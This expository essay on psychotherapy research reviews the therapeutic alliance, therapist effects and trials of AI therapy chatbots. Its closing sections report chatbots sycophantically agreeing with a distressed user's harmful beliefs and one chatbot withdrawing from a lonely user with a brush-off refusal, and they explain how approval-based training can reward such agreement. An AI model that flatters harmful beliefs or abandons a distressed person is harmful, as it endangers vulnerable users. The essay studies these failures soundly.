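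Flückiger and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effect size of d = 0.58. Clients were not randomly assigned a good alliance, so this d does not measure the effect a good alliance would have on someone who lacked one. It is therefore not comparable with the effect sizes from trials, many of which are smaller.

The figure for empathy is nearly identical. Elliott and colleagues (2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome. Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist identified the client's feelings.

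### Why the pie charts are unsound

Many textbooks and training courses show a pie chart that divides the credit for improvement among several factors. The best known comes from the psychologist Michael Lambert, who in 1992 attributed 40% of improvement to the client and events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation and 15% to techniques. Lambert acknowledged that he had not used a statistical procedure to derive these percentages. Better statistics would not fix the chart, because improvement cannot be divided into separate shares for each factor.

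One problem is that ratings of the alliance and empathy overlap. Each accounts for about 8% of the variation, but together they account for less than 16%. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) confirms that clients who find their therapist empathic also tend to report a good alliance. If the two ratings correlated at 0.5, for example, they would jointly account for about 10%.

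The share of variation in outcomes that the alliance explains also doesn't tell us how much of the improvement it causes. If every client at a clinic trusted their therapist equally, the alliance would explain none of the variation there, even if nobody could have improved without it. Factors can also work through one another. Ruth's warmth may persuade Dana to meet her sister, and the meeting may lift Dana's mood. It then makes no sense to ask what percentage of the improvement came from the warmth.

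### Three other ways to get the same correlation

Suppose Dana gives Ruth a high alliance rating in week five and has recovered by week twelve. The good relationship may have helped her recover. But Dana may have rated Ruth highly because she had been feeling better since week three. She may be someone who gets on with most people and would have done well with any therapist. Or she may just tend to give cheerful answers, which would affect both questionnaires because she fills in both.

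The last explanation, cheerful answering, is the easiest to check. If it accounted for most of the correlation, the correlation should nearly vanish when someone other than the client rates the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of 0.25 for clients' ratings and 0.22 for therapists' and outside observers' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 for outcomes that do not depend on a questionnaire, such as days of sobriety or a return to the hospital. Cheerful answering therefore probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

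The evidence on early improvement is less clear. Alliance ratings from the last few sessions correlate with outcomes at 0.30, and ratings from the first five at 0.22. This gap could arise because improvement raises ratings, but also because measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly. Even the early ratings may partly reflect improvement, since many clients have begun to feel better by session five.

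Researchers have also adjusted statistically for how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported the correlation between relationship and outcome with and without adjustment, it fell only from 0.25 to 0.22 after adjustment. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) also found that the link remained after adjustment, using 60 samples. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured, which usually includes a client's symptom score at intake and less often how likable or determined the client is.

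### Following the same client from week to week

A stronger method compares each client with themselves across sessions. Dana may be an easy client, but she is as easy in week three as in week four, so that cannot explain why she feels better after one session than after another.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, applied this method to 17 sets of data from nine countries, with 5,350 patients in their first seven sessions. The patients usually rated their symptoms before each session and the alliance after it. The researchers expressed every score relative to the patient's own average and fitted a model of this form:

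symptoms next session = b₁ × alliance this session + b₂ × symptoms this session + error

The estimate of b₁ was −0.065. When patients rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations below their own average. If Dana's weekly PHQ-9 totals have a standard deviation of 3 points, an unusually good session with Ruth would be followed by a score about 0.2 points lower.

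The reverse effect also appeared. Patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower after that session, with a coefficient of −0.148. This is more than twice the size of the other coefficient, but the two aren't directly comparable because this effect spans about 50 minutes and the other spans a week. Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance and fewer symptoms each contribute to the other. The alliance mattered slightly more for patients with generally good alliances and slightly less for those with severe symptoms.

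So early improvement raises alliance ratings, but it cannot easily account for the whole link. The method still cannot rule out other causes that change from week to week. If Dana's sister starts visiting, Dana may feel warmer toward Ruth on Tuesday and less depressed the following Tuesday, though neither change caused the other. Another weakness is that the same person gave both ratings. The effect also varied considerably between data sets, and the researchers excluded one because its results were so extreme.

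### Easier clients or better therapists

Another approach separates the therapist's contribution to the alliance from the client's. Suppose a clinic assigns new clients to whichever therapist has a free hour, and Ruth's clients report better alliances on average than a colleague's. Ruth is unlikely to have just been given easier clients. If her clients also recover more often, something about Ruth is probably responsible.

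Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) examined 331 clients of 80 therapists. Therapists with better average alliances had better results, but among the clients of any one therapist, those who reported a better alliance did no better than the rest. We would see the opposite if alliance and improvement were correlated only because some clients are easier to help.

Because later studies gave mixed results, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) repeated their earlier pooled analysis with far more data in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*. Reviewers now generally accept the main finding. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, an overview of the field, therapists whose alliances are better on average also treat their clients somewhat more successfully. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences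 between therapists mattered more than differences between the clients of one therapist.

This makes the easy-client explanation unconvincing, but it does not show that the alliance itself causes improvement. A therapist who is good at forming alliances may also be good at identifying a client's problem and choosing a treatment for it. Her clients would then like her and recover, but their recovery might have little to do with liking her.

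### What would count as proof

Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) argued that all this evidence falls short. To show that some ingredient of therapy causes recovery, they wrote, researchers need to establish five things:

- The ingredient changes before the symptoms do.
- More of it brings more improvement.
- Nothing else explains both changes.
- Experiments that alter the ingredient also alter the outcome.
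- A sound theory explains how it works.

They concluded that no common or specific ingredient had met all five requirements, and therefore that nobody knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific techniques or both.

Defenders of the alliance can now cite the session-by-session analysis, published a year later, as evidence about the order of events. Flückiger and colleagues had already conceded in 2018 that they lacked experimental proof. They called the alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor", but only in the sense that researchers use for studies over time. They thought experimental proof was impossible because researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship, and cannot assign an alliance as they would a pill, since two people create it together.

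Researchers can vary how a helper behaves, even if they cannot dictate the relationship that results. Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) gave sham acupuncture to patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Some patients had a practitioner who said very little, and others had one who was warm, attentive and confident. After three weeks, 62% of those with the warm practitioner reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those with the silent one and 28% of those on a waiting list. The warm practitioner also spent much longer with each patient at the first visit, and the results may not apply to depression, but the experiment shows that a trial can test the effect of a helper's behaviour.

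The supervision trial by Bambling and colleagues is closer to therapy because its supervisors focused on the alliance, but supervision may also have helped the therapists in other ways.

For now, the experimental evidence is somewhat better for techniques than for the alliance. In the RESiLIENT trial, researchers could assign behavioral activation to some people and not others, then compare the results. The most reasonable reading of the alliance evidence is that a good relationship probably causes some improvement, but improvement also strengthens the relationship, so the relationship's true effect on improvement is smaller than a correlation of 0.28 suggests.

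### How much therapists differ

Standard-setters can write a safety standard before researchers establish whether a good alliance causes improvement. They could examine whether some helpers reliably get better results than others, and whether a test can identify those helpers in advance.

The therapist effect is usually between 5% and 10% of the variation in outcomes. Researchers do not always find one, and two teams who analyzed the same large American depression trial reached opposite conclusions, partly because they treated unusual therapists differently. The square root of the share gives the spread between therapists in standard deviations. For a share of 8%:

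√0.08 = 0.28

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, clients of a therapist one standard deviation better than average would end 1.4 points lower than average. They would end 2.8 points lower (d = 0.57) than clients of a therapist one standard deviation worse than average. In SUMMIT, the difference between specialists and nonspecialists was about d = 0.07. The individual helper may therefore matter a good deal more than whether that helper is a specialist.

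### A test with filmed clients

Rating a therapist's skill in real sessions is difficult, because a hostile client can make a good therapist look clumsy. Timothy Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every therapist the same clients on film. Their test of *facilitative interpersonal skills* has four steps:

1. The researchers picked difficult moments from recordings of real therapy. One client is angry and says "You can't help me". Another is withdrawn, a third defers to the therapist about everything, and a fourth is controlling and blames others.
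2. Actors learned the transcripts and performed two short scenes for each client, facing the camera.
3. The person taking the test watches the eight scenes, and at set points replies aloud as if the client were in the room. A recorder captures the first, unrehearsed answer.
4. Trained raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on several skills.

The current version of the test rates eight skills: verbal fluency, raising hope, persuasiveness, emotional expression, warmth, empathy, forming a bond, and repairing the relationship when something goes wrong. Like the ENACT role-plays for lay helpers, it measures behavior rather than credentials. It includes persuasiveness and raising hope, which Frank and Wampold consider essential and which a scale for kindness alone would miss.

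Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, gave the test to 25 therapists at a university counseling center, where 1,141 clients had completed a 45-item distress questionnaire before every session. Clients improved by about one point per session on average. At that rate, a client would have needed about 14 sessions to improve by 14 points, which is a large enough change to be confident that it is real. With the fastest therapist it would have taken about 11 sessions, and with the second slowest about 21. The slowest therapist's clients improved by only 0.27 points per session, so they would have needed more than 50.

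Therapists who scored higher on the filmed test had clients who improved faster, with a correlation of 0.47. The therapist's sex, theoretical school and share of working time spent on therapy made no difference. Older therapists did better, but this advantage was no longer significant after adjusting for test scores. Therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict results either.

With so few therapists, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers also removed the slowest therapist before they tested the link. Most of the sessions came before the therapists took the test, so success with clients might have given some of them the confidence to answer well. A later study helps with this last problem. In *Integrating exploration and prediction in computational psychotherapy science*, Fisher, Stone and colleagues (2024) report that trainee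 psychologists' scores predicted how their clients fared more than a year afterward.

### Biologists and historians as therapists

The counseling center study could not separate skill from training, because all the therapists were trained or in training. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) separated the two in an experiment modeled on Strupp and Hadley's study of the Vanderbilt professors.

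The therapists were 23 doctoral students. Eleven had completed at least two years of a clinical psychology program. The other 12 were studying subjects such as biology, chemistry and history, and had no training in therapy. The researchers chose the students from 56 applicants, considering only those who scored in the top or bottom quarter on a questionnaire about their own social skills. Students in the high-skill group also had to score above average on the filmed test. Both the high-skill and low-skill groups included trained and untrained students.

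The researchers screened 2,713 undergraduates and invited those who reported severe distress on two occasions and had a diagnosable disorder. They excluded anyone at risk of suicide. After random assignment, 45 people completed the study with a therapist and 20 with no treatment. The therapists had a 45-minute briefing on clinic procedures and could then help however they thought best over seven weekly sessions. The lead researcher reviewed a recording of every session and had to step in twice, once when an untrained therapist was holding sessions with the door open and once when another wanted to take session notes home.

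The table shows average scores on the same distress questionnaire, on which higher is worse and 64 or more suggests a clinical problem.

| Group | Before | After the sessions | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill therapists | 87.8 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Low-skill therapists | 81.5 | 67.9 | 66.4 |
| No treatment | 80.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

Clients of high-skill therapists improved by 27 points and clients of low-skill therapists by about 14, while the untreated group improved by 9 to 10. High-skill therapists' clients did better than the untreated group on six of seven measures, and low-skill therapists' clients on only two. Clinical training made a negligible difference, and it did not make high-skill therapists any better.

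The alliance followed the same pattern. High-skill therapists had better alliance ratings from the first session, and their ratings kept rising while those of low-skill therapists stayed almost flat. Trained therapists reported faster improvement in their alliances than untrained therapists did, but their clients reported no such difference.

### How far to trust the trial

Random assignment addresses the easy-client explanation better than any of the correlational studies. But the researchers could not assign social skill, so they chose people who already had it, and such people may also be more intelligent, confident or attractive. The researchers also did not measure what the therapists did in their sessions. The trial therefore shows that something about socially skilled people helped their clients, but not that it was the relationship.

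The size of the effect is also uncertain. The high-skill group's clients started about 6 points worse, and people with extreme scores tend to improve more anyway. If we compare only the scores after the sessions, the groups differ by 7 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. On one symptom scale, the two groups improved equally. The researchers also left out the middle half of applicants, so the two groups of therapists differed more than two therapists a client would normally choose between.

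A bigger problem for using the filmed test as a standard is that scores on it did not predict improvement in this trial when Anderson and colleagues analyzed them separately, whereas the students' ratings of their own social skills did. The counseling center study had found the reverse. Both studies suggest that interpersonal skill matters, but they support different measures of it.

The trial's evidence about training is weaker than its evidence about skill. With 21 clients of trained therapists and 24 of untrained ones, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.5. The trained students were also partway through their degrees, and nobody asked them to use a particular technique. A psychologist who uses exposure for obsessive-compulsive disorder might well do better than an untrained person with good interpersonal skills.

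The clients were also unusual because they were as distressed as many people who seek therapy but had not sought it, and the researchers paid them to take part. Reluctant clients may need a skilled therapist more than willing ones do. Among the clients who dropped out early, six had a low-skill therapist and one had a high-skill therapist. Three of the six quit after a phone call to arrange the first meeting. The trial also excluded people at risk of suicide, so it cannot show whether a socially skilled biologist would know what to do in a crisis.

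### Can programs teach these skills, or only select for them?

The evidence that clinical degrees build interpersonal skill is mixed, so a license is an uncertain sign of that skill. According to *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, courses aimed at these skills can raise scores on the filmed test, but ordinary training may not. One study found higher scores among students further along in a five-year psychology program, while another that tracked individual students over time found no gain. The protocol's research team in Vienna plans to compare students of psychotherapy, nursing, teaching and the sciences at three stages of their degrees.

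Programs can also select helpers for their skill, as SUMMIT did when it auditioned its nonspecialists but not its specialists. If interpersonal skill matters as much as Anderson's trial suggests, the audition may explain part of the nonspecialists' success. A program that copied SUMMIT's training but accepted every volunteer might then get worse results.

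## Whether AI helpers improve outcomes, and through what

Programs can select helpers like Ruth for their interpersonal skill but can't copy them, while a company can run millions of copies of a language model that writes much as Ruth talks. Researchers have begun to test in trials whether people who talk with such a model get better, but few of these trials can show which ingredient is responsible for any improvement.

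### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built with generative AI. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) used social media advertisements to recruit 210 US adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot on their phones, with a daily prompt to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

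Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* reports that after four weeks, the Therabot group had improved more than the comparison group, with effect sizes of d = 0.85 for depression, 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for eating disorder symptoms. The differences were slightly larger at eight weeks. Participants used the chatbot for about six hours on average, equivalent to eight 45-minute therapy sessions. They rated their working alliance with it about as highly as clients rate theirs with human therapists.

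These are large effects for an app, but the control was a waiting list. In the RESiLIENT trial, the advantage of behavioral activation was 0.34 smaller when compared with weekly self-checks than with a waiting list. If Therabot's advantage on depression shrank by the same amount, it would be about 0.5. This is a rough estimate, because RESiLIENT's participants had milder symptoms than Therabot's.

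The trial also cannot show which part of Therabot helped, because its users received techniques, conversation and human oversight together, while people on the waiting list received none of these. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes its designers as wanting to combine evidence-based techniques with "important nonspecific factors". They credited its success to those techniques, unrestricted access and open-ended, personal dialogue, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Staff also monitored the chatbot. They stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct medical advice it should not have given, according to a vendor's blog post, *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

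### Harder comparisons

Reviews that pool many trials find smaller benefits. The newest review of generative AI tools combined 20 trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 14 of these had a high risk of bias, only two had a low risk, and few followed people beyond three months.

The table compares its results with those of three other 2026 reviews, some of which include older chatbots with scripted replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers one kind of therapy, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* one condition, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* university students. Positive numbers mean better results with the chatbot, and the plausible range is in parentheses.

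| What the review pooled | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools, various controls | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Cognitive behavioral chatbots, various controls | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Chatbots for depression, various controls | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not covered |
| Chatbots for students, against little or no help | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
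| Chatbots for students, against another chatbot | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | No reliable effect |

Even the small benefit of generative tools for depression is uncertain, because a more cautious calculation widened the range of plausible effects to include zero. The comparison with another chatbot rests on just two trials, both of which tested MYLO against ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. Both programs predate language models, so the trials provide little evidence about current systems.

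In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users had slightly better depression and anxiety scores at the end, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It therefore leaves open whether a chatbot made for therapy helps more than the general assistants most people use.

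Other recent results are mixed. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. Limbic, the British company behind the Unpacked voice agent, compared another of its products, a chatbot, with digital workbooks in a trial of 540 people. Limbic's post reports that the chatbot's users spent 3.8 times as long on the material. Those who tried its personalized features had a larger fall in anxiety, but they chose to try them, and keen users might have improved more anyway.

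### The same course with human or AI feedback

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared AI with human helpers in a trial of 263 Swedish adults. The trial used a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioral therapy, with exercises in facing feared situations. Four groups received weekly written feedback on their homework, two from a therapist and two from an OpenAI model. Within each pair, the researchers told one group that a human wrote the feedback and the other that an AI did. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list.

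The human helpers were three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students near the end of their clinical training. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent, but never changed one.

The main outcome was the score on a social anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 68. People started at about 40. In the table, a negative number means the first-named group ended up less anxious.

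| Comparison | Difference in points (plausible range) | Size of d |
|---|---|---|
| Any version of the course against waiting | −13.6 (−18.0 to −9.3) | 1.23 |
| Feedback against no feedback | 1.0 (−4.7 to 6.6) | 0.09 |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 1.2 (−3.6 to 5.9) | 0.10 |
| Told "AI" against told "human" | −0.7 (−5.5 to 4.1) | 0.07 |

AI feedback came close to human feedback, but the trial did not show noninferiority because the plausible range for the difference extended well past the 3.3-point margin. The researchers had planned for 480 participants, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups answered the final questionnaire.

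People who worked through the course without feedback did just as well as those who received it, so the trial found no sign that feedback from either the AI or the therapists helped. If the therapists' feedback added nothing, the AI's feedback could match it without helping anyone. This result is also uncertain, because only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered at the end, and they may have been the most determined. Still, most of the benefit probably came from the course itself, which the researchers based on a Swedish self-help book.

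### How well chatbots deliver techniques

People wrote the lessons for that course and for the RESiLIENT app in advance. A chatbot that treats Dana in conversation has the harder task of choosing a technique and fitting it to her. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University tested this in a study for the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*.

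Sixty-five students with mild or moderate problems, such as nerves about presentations, each had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioral therapy with a chatbot. One language model wrote the replies, while another tracked the time and the conversation and signaled when to move from building rapport to explaining the problem and then to an intervention. Graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum of 66 points and on which a score of 40 counts as competent.

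The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies, but the difference was not significant when the researchers used only the six best of those studies. The chatbot outscored humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It was less reliable at identifying the belief behind a problem, leading students to discover things for themselves, and adapting the method to the person.

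The comparison with humans is loose because the raters knew they were scoring an AI and the human scores came from different clients. The variation between sessions does not depend on that comparison, and it matters for a safety standard because a chatbot with an acceptable average may still fail Dana.

Better engineering may reduce this problem. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a Limbic trial in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text session. A language model with an added "cognitive layer" delivered cognitive behavioral therapy better than licensed therapists and models without the layer. Limbic sells such systems, and the result concerns how well the therapy was delivered, not whether participants recovered.

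Researchers can also test what a technique contributes by keeping the model the same and changing the therapy. Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anna vs. Judith* with 102 Swedish adults who had social anxiety. For four weeks, one group used a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioral techniques, including exposure. Another used a chatbot that explored hidden feelings and recurring patterns in relationships, as psychodynamic therapy does. A third group was on a waiting list. Both chatbots ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

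The two therapies did not differ significantly. At four weeks, neither was significantly better than waiting, with effects of 0.18 for the cognitive behavioral version and 0.43 for the psychodynamic one. A month later the effects were 0.51 and 0.65, and only the psychodynamic effect was significant. With 34 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more, so it is weak evidence that the techniques are interchangeable. Because the participants' phones encrypted the conversations, the researchers could not check how differently the two chatbots behaved.

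### What an alliance score means when the helper is software

Participants in that trial reported a good alliance with both chatbots, scoring it about 22 out of 30 after one week and 25 after four. But at four weeks, neither chatbot had clearly outperformed the waiting list. This suggests that people can rate their alliance with a chatbot highly without clearly benefiting from it, although the ratings may be inflated if participants who disliked the chatbots stopped answering.

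Researchers often measure this *digital working alliance* by lightly editing a questionnaire for human therapy. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a voice and text chatbot called Clare, replaced "the app" with "Clare". Some items still make sense after such a change. For example, Dana can judge whether she and a chatbot agree on what she should work on. But an item on whether they respect each other is partly about the chatbot's respect for her, which may not exist. Her answer is still worth knowing because it shows how the conversation felt to her.

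*From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl, 2026) argues that even agreement on goals and tasks can be misleading. Suppose Dana decides to stop seeing her sister so as not to burden her, and a sycophantic chatbot helps her plan it. Dana could truthfully report that she and the chatbot fully agree on goals and tasks. Ruth would question the plan, and Dana might rate their alliance lower that week. But human alliances can grow stronger when two people repair such a strain. Brünahl would therefore use alliance scales only for systems that can challenge a user and repair the resulting strain, and thinks current systems don't yet meet that standard.

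The evidence that these scores predict improvement is weak. In the Swedish feedback trial, people with a better alliance had slightly less social anxiety in the next phase of the course, with a standardized coefficient of −0.07. Anxiety did not predict later alliance. The coefficient is about the same size as the session-to-session effect in human therapy, but the human therapy analysis compared each client with themselves, while the Swedish one compared different people. The Swedish analysis also combined people who had human feedback with those who had AI feedback, and Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring say the result would not be significant after correction for multiple tests. In the trial of two AI therapies, the link was not significant among the 38 people analyzed.

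A good alliance may partly reflect how often people use a chatbot. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people with higher alliance scores used chatbots more often, but not for longer at a time. In the Clare study, however, alliance and use did not follow the same pattern.

### ChatGPT's replies and therapists' replies

Hatch and colleagues (2025) compared replies from ChatGPT and experienced therapists to 18 short descriptions of problems in couples therapy. About 830 people did little better than chance at guessing whether ChatGPT or a therapist had written each reply. They generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on qualities of good therapy such as empathy. ChatGPT's replies were longer and more descriptive, which may explain part of the difference in ratings.

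Clinicians seem better at telling AI replies from human ones. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, asked clinicians to rate replies to patients in an online therapy program without telling them which were written by AI. The clinicians rated the AI and human replies similar in quality, but correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. Some found the AI replies polished but generic, at times too empathetic, and not challenging enough.

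These studies show that a language model can produce relational behavior that readers value. But readers who see only one reply cannot tell whether the next question would take account of the client's answer. The Aarhus chatbot had trouble adapting to the person over a whole session.

### When people know it is AI

People often judge help less favorably once they learn that AI is involved. *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, in Psychiatric News, reports a study in which Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults to imagine therapy with a human therapist who might use AI to help with communication. Therapy without AI scored 6.57 out of 7 for acceptability. The score was 2.89 points lower when the therapist openly used AI in text-based therapy, and 4.80 points lower when the therapist used it secretly.

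This *label effect* could make the same words less effective by weakening the expectation pathway in Wampold's model. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring cite a drug trial in which such an effect was large. Patients who took an antidepressant but thought it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

Before the feedback trial began, 74% of people rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined feedback from a human. But participants who were told an AI wrote their feedback improved as much as those told a human did. The plausible range includes a disadvantage of up to 4.1 points (d = 0.37) for those told "AI". Many participants also doubted what they were told. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those told "human" averaged 46.5 and those told "AI" averaged 26.5.

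SUMMIT's clients likewise tended to prefer a specialist beforehand and did about as well with a nurse or midwife. Expectations may matter less once people have tried the help. They could matter more at the start, because someone who refuses to use AI gets no benefit from it. The feedback trial may have missed this effect, since everyone in it had volunteered knowing that an AI might write to them. Laws that require disclosure may therefore reduce the number of people who use AI more than they reduce the benefit to each user.

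### Can a machine do what a relationship does?

Those who think common factors transfer to machines judge each factor by its effect on the client. A believable explanation gives Dana hope, an accurate reply makes her feel understood, and a plan gets her out of the flat. If text can do all this, it may not matter whether a person wrote it. Some people in the feedback trial wrote back to thank an AI they apparently took for a therapist. They said nobody had ever understood them so well, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026).

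A machine might have an advantage over a human helper. One user of the psychodynamic chatbot found it easier to be honest with because they tended to adjust what they told people to match what those people seemed to expect.

Others think a relationship needs someone who cares. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, argue that people learn what they are worth partly from how others regard them. When Dana says she is a burden and Ruth stays interested, Dana gets some evidence against her belief, because Ruth could have been bored or irritated. A chatbot would answer anyone kindly, and if Dana knows this, she learns nothing about herself from its kindness. They call this the *genuineness gap*.

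They also describe a *credibility gap*. Society recognizes therapists as healers, which may make clients more willing to accept a challenge or do their homework. Ruth also has something at stake, because she gives up an hour and could lose her license or her place in the program.

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, add that chatbots mostly reflect and organize what users already think, whereas another person can notice what they have missed. They accept that chatbots may bring relief this way, but doubt that it leads to lasting change. Chang and Ruffman (2026), in *A conceptual review*, find that current models fall short of several requirements of competent therapy. Better models could overcome both objections, for instance by pointing out a pattern Dana had not noticed, but even perfect wording would not close the genuineness gap.

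That gap probably matters more for some problems than for others. A man learning to leave the house without checking the stove does not need his helper to like him. Dana's trouble is partly a belief about how other people see her, so the objection is stronger in her case. Herbener and Damholdt also acknowledge that people differ in how far they attribute a mind to a chatbot.

In the feedback trial, people who thought an AI was writing to them rated the alliance only 0.65 points lower on a 30-point scale, which was not significant. If the genuineness gap were large, the difference should have been larger. But weekly notes about homework allow for little relationship, and the trial could easily have missed a gap that matters in longer therapy.

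### Varying warmth and technique in the same model

Researchers can use software to run an experiment that would be very difficult with human therapists. They could instruct one model to be either warm or merely polite, and either to deliver behavioral activation or to listen without using a particular technique. They would randomly assign depressed adults to one of the four versions, with the same crisis procedures in each. The table uses invented numbers to show how many PHQ-9 points each group might improve by under three explanations.

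| Version | If only technique matters | If only warmth matters | If each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with behavioral activation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Polite, with behavioral activation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Warm, listening only | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Polite, listening only | 3 | 3 | 3 |

About 790 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 for either ingredient, because each person counts in both comparisons. Testing whether one ingredient's effect depends on the other would take about 3,100 people to detect a difference of the same size, which is fewer than RESiLIENT analyzed. Raters would have to check the transcripts, because an instruction to be less warm might also make the model explain behavioral activation less clearly.

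Such a trial would show whether warm words help, but not whether it matters that nobody means them. To test that, researchers would need to keep the words the same and vary whether a person is involved. In one group, a trained volunteer could read Dana's messages and the model's draft replies, and send each draft only if the volunteer agreed with it. In the other group, the model would reply directly. The researchers could tell both groups how their replies were produced. If the volunteers rarely rejected a draft and their group still improved more, a person's involvement would have helped beyond the text itself. The trial could not separate the effect of the volunteer's care from that of Dana's belief that somebody cared, but on Herbener and Damholdt's account, the benefit comes largely from the belief.

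## Where supportive behavior makes AI less safe

The volunteer in that experiment read every draft, so they could also protect Dana by stopping one that sounded kind but was wrong. Most people who confide in an AI have nobody checking its replies. This is the greatest weakness of a relational standard, because it would reward behavior that helps people on average, and some of that behavior can seriously harm a particular person.

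### Accepting a feeling and agreeing with a belief

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that her sister would be better off if Dana stopped calling. The chatbot could reply that stepping back takes real love and that her sister will understand. Or it could say that this sounds like a lonely thing to believe and that it doesn't know what her sister thinks, then ask whether Dana has thought about ending her life. Both replies accept how Dana feels, but the first also agrees with a belief that is probably false and may be a sign of suicide risk.

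In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues describe a subtler version of this mistake. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counselors wrote instructions telling language models to follow cognitive behavioral therapy, and tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions. The models included GPT versions from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 more sessions that the researchers had simulated from real transcripts.

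In one of those sessions, a client wrote that her father seemed to wish she had never been born, and that she was a burden. The model repeated both thoughts sympathetically and questioned neither. All three psychologists thought it had made things worse by supporting beliefs that a therapist would have challenged. A more lenient reader might say that it validated only her pain, because it called the first thought a "feeling".

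Iftikhar and colleagues also saw a chatbot fail by withdrawing rather than by agreeing. When a user wrote that they felt lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One of the psychologists called this abandonment, because the user had just been describing rejection. The study had no human comparison group and was not designed to measure how often such failures happen.

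### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Developers commonly refine a language model by asking people which of two replies they prefer, then adjusting the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. To someone in distress, agreement can look like empathy, so the model may learn both from the same ratings.

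The text that models learn from may add to the problem. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm wording and agreement often occur together in it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest both explanations in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate, but not which explanation is right.

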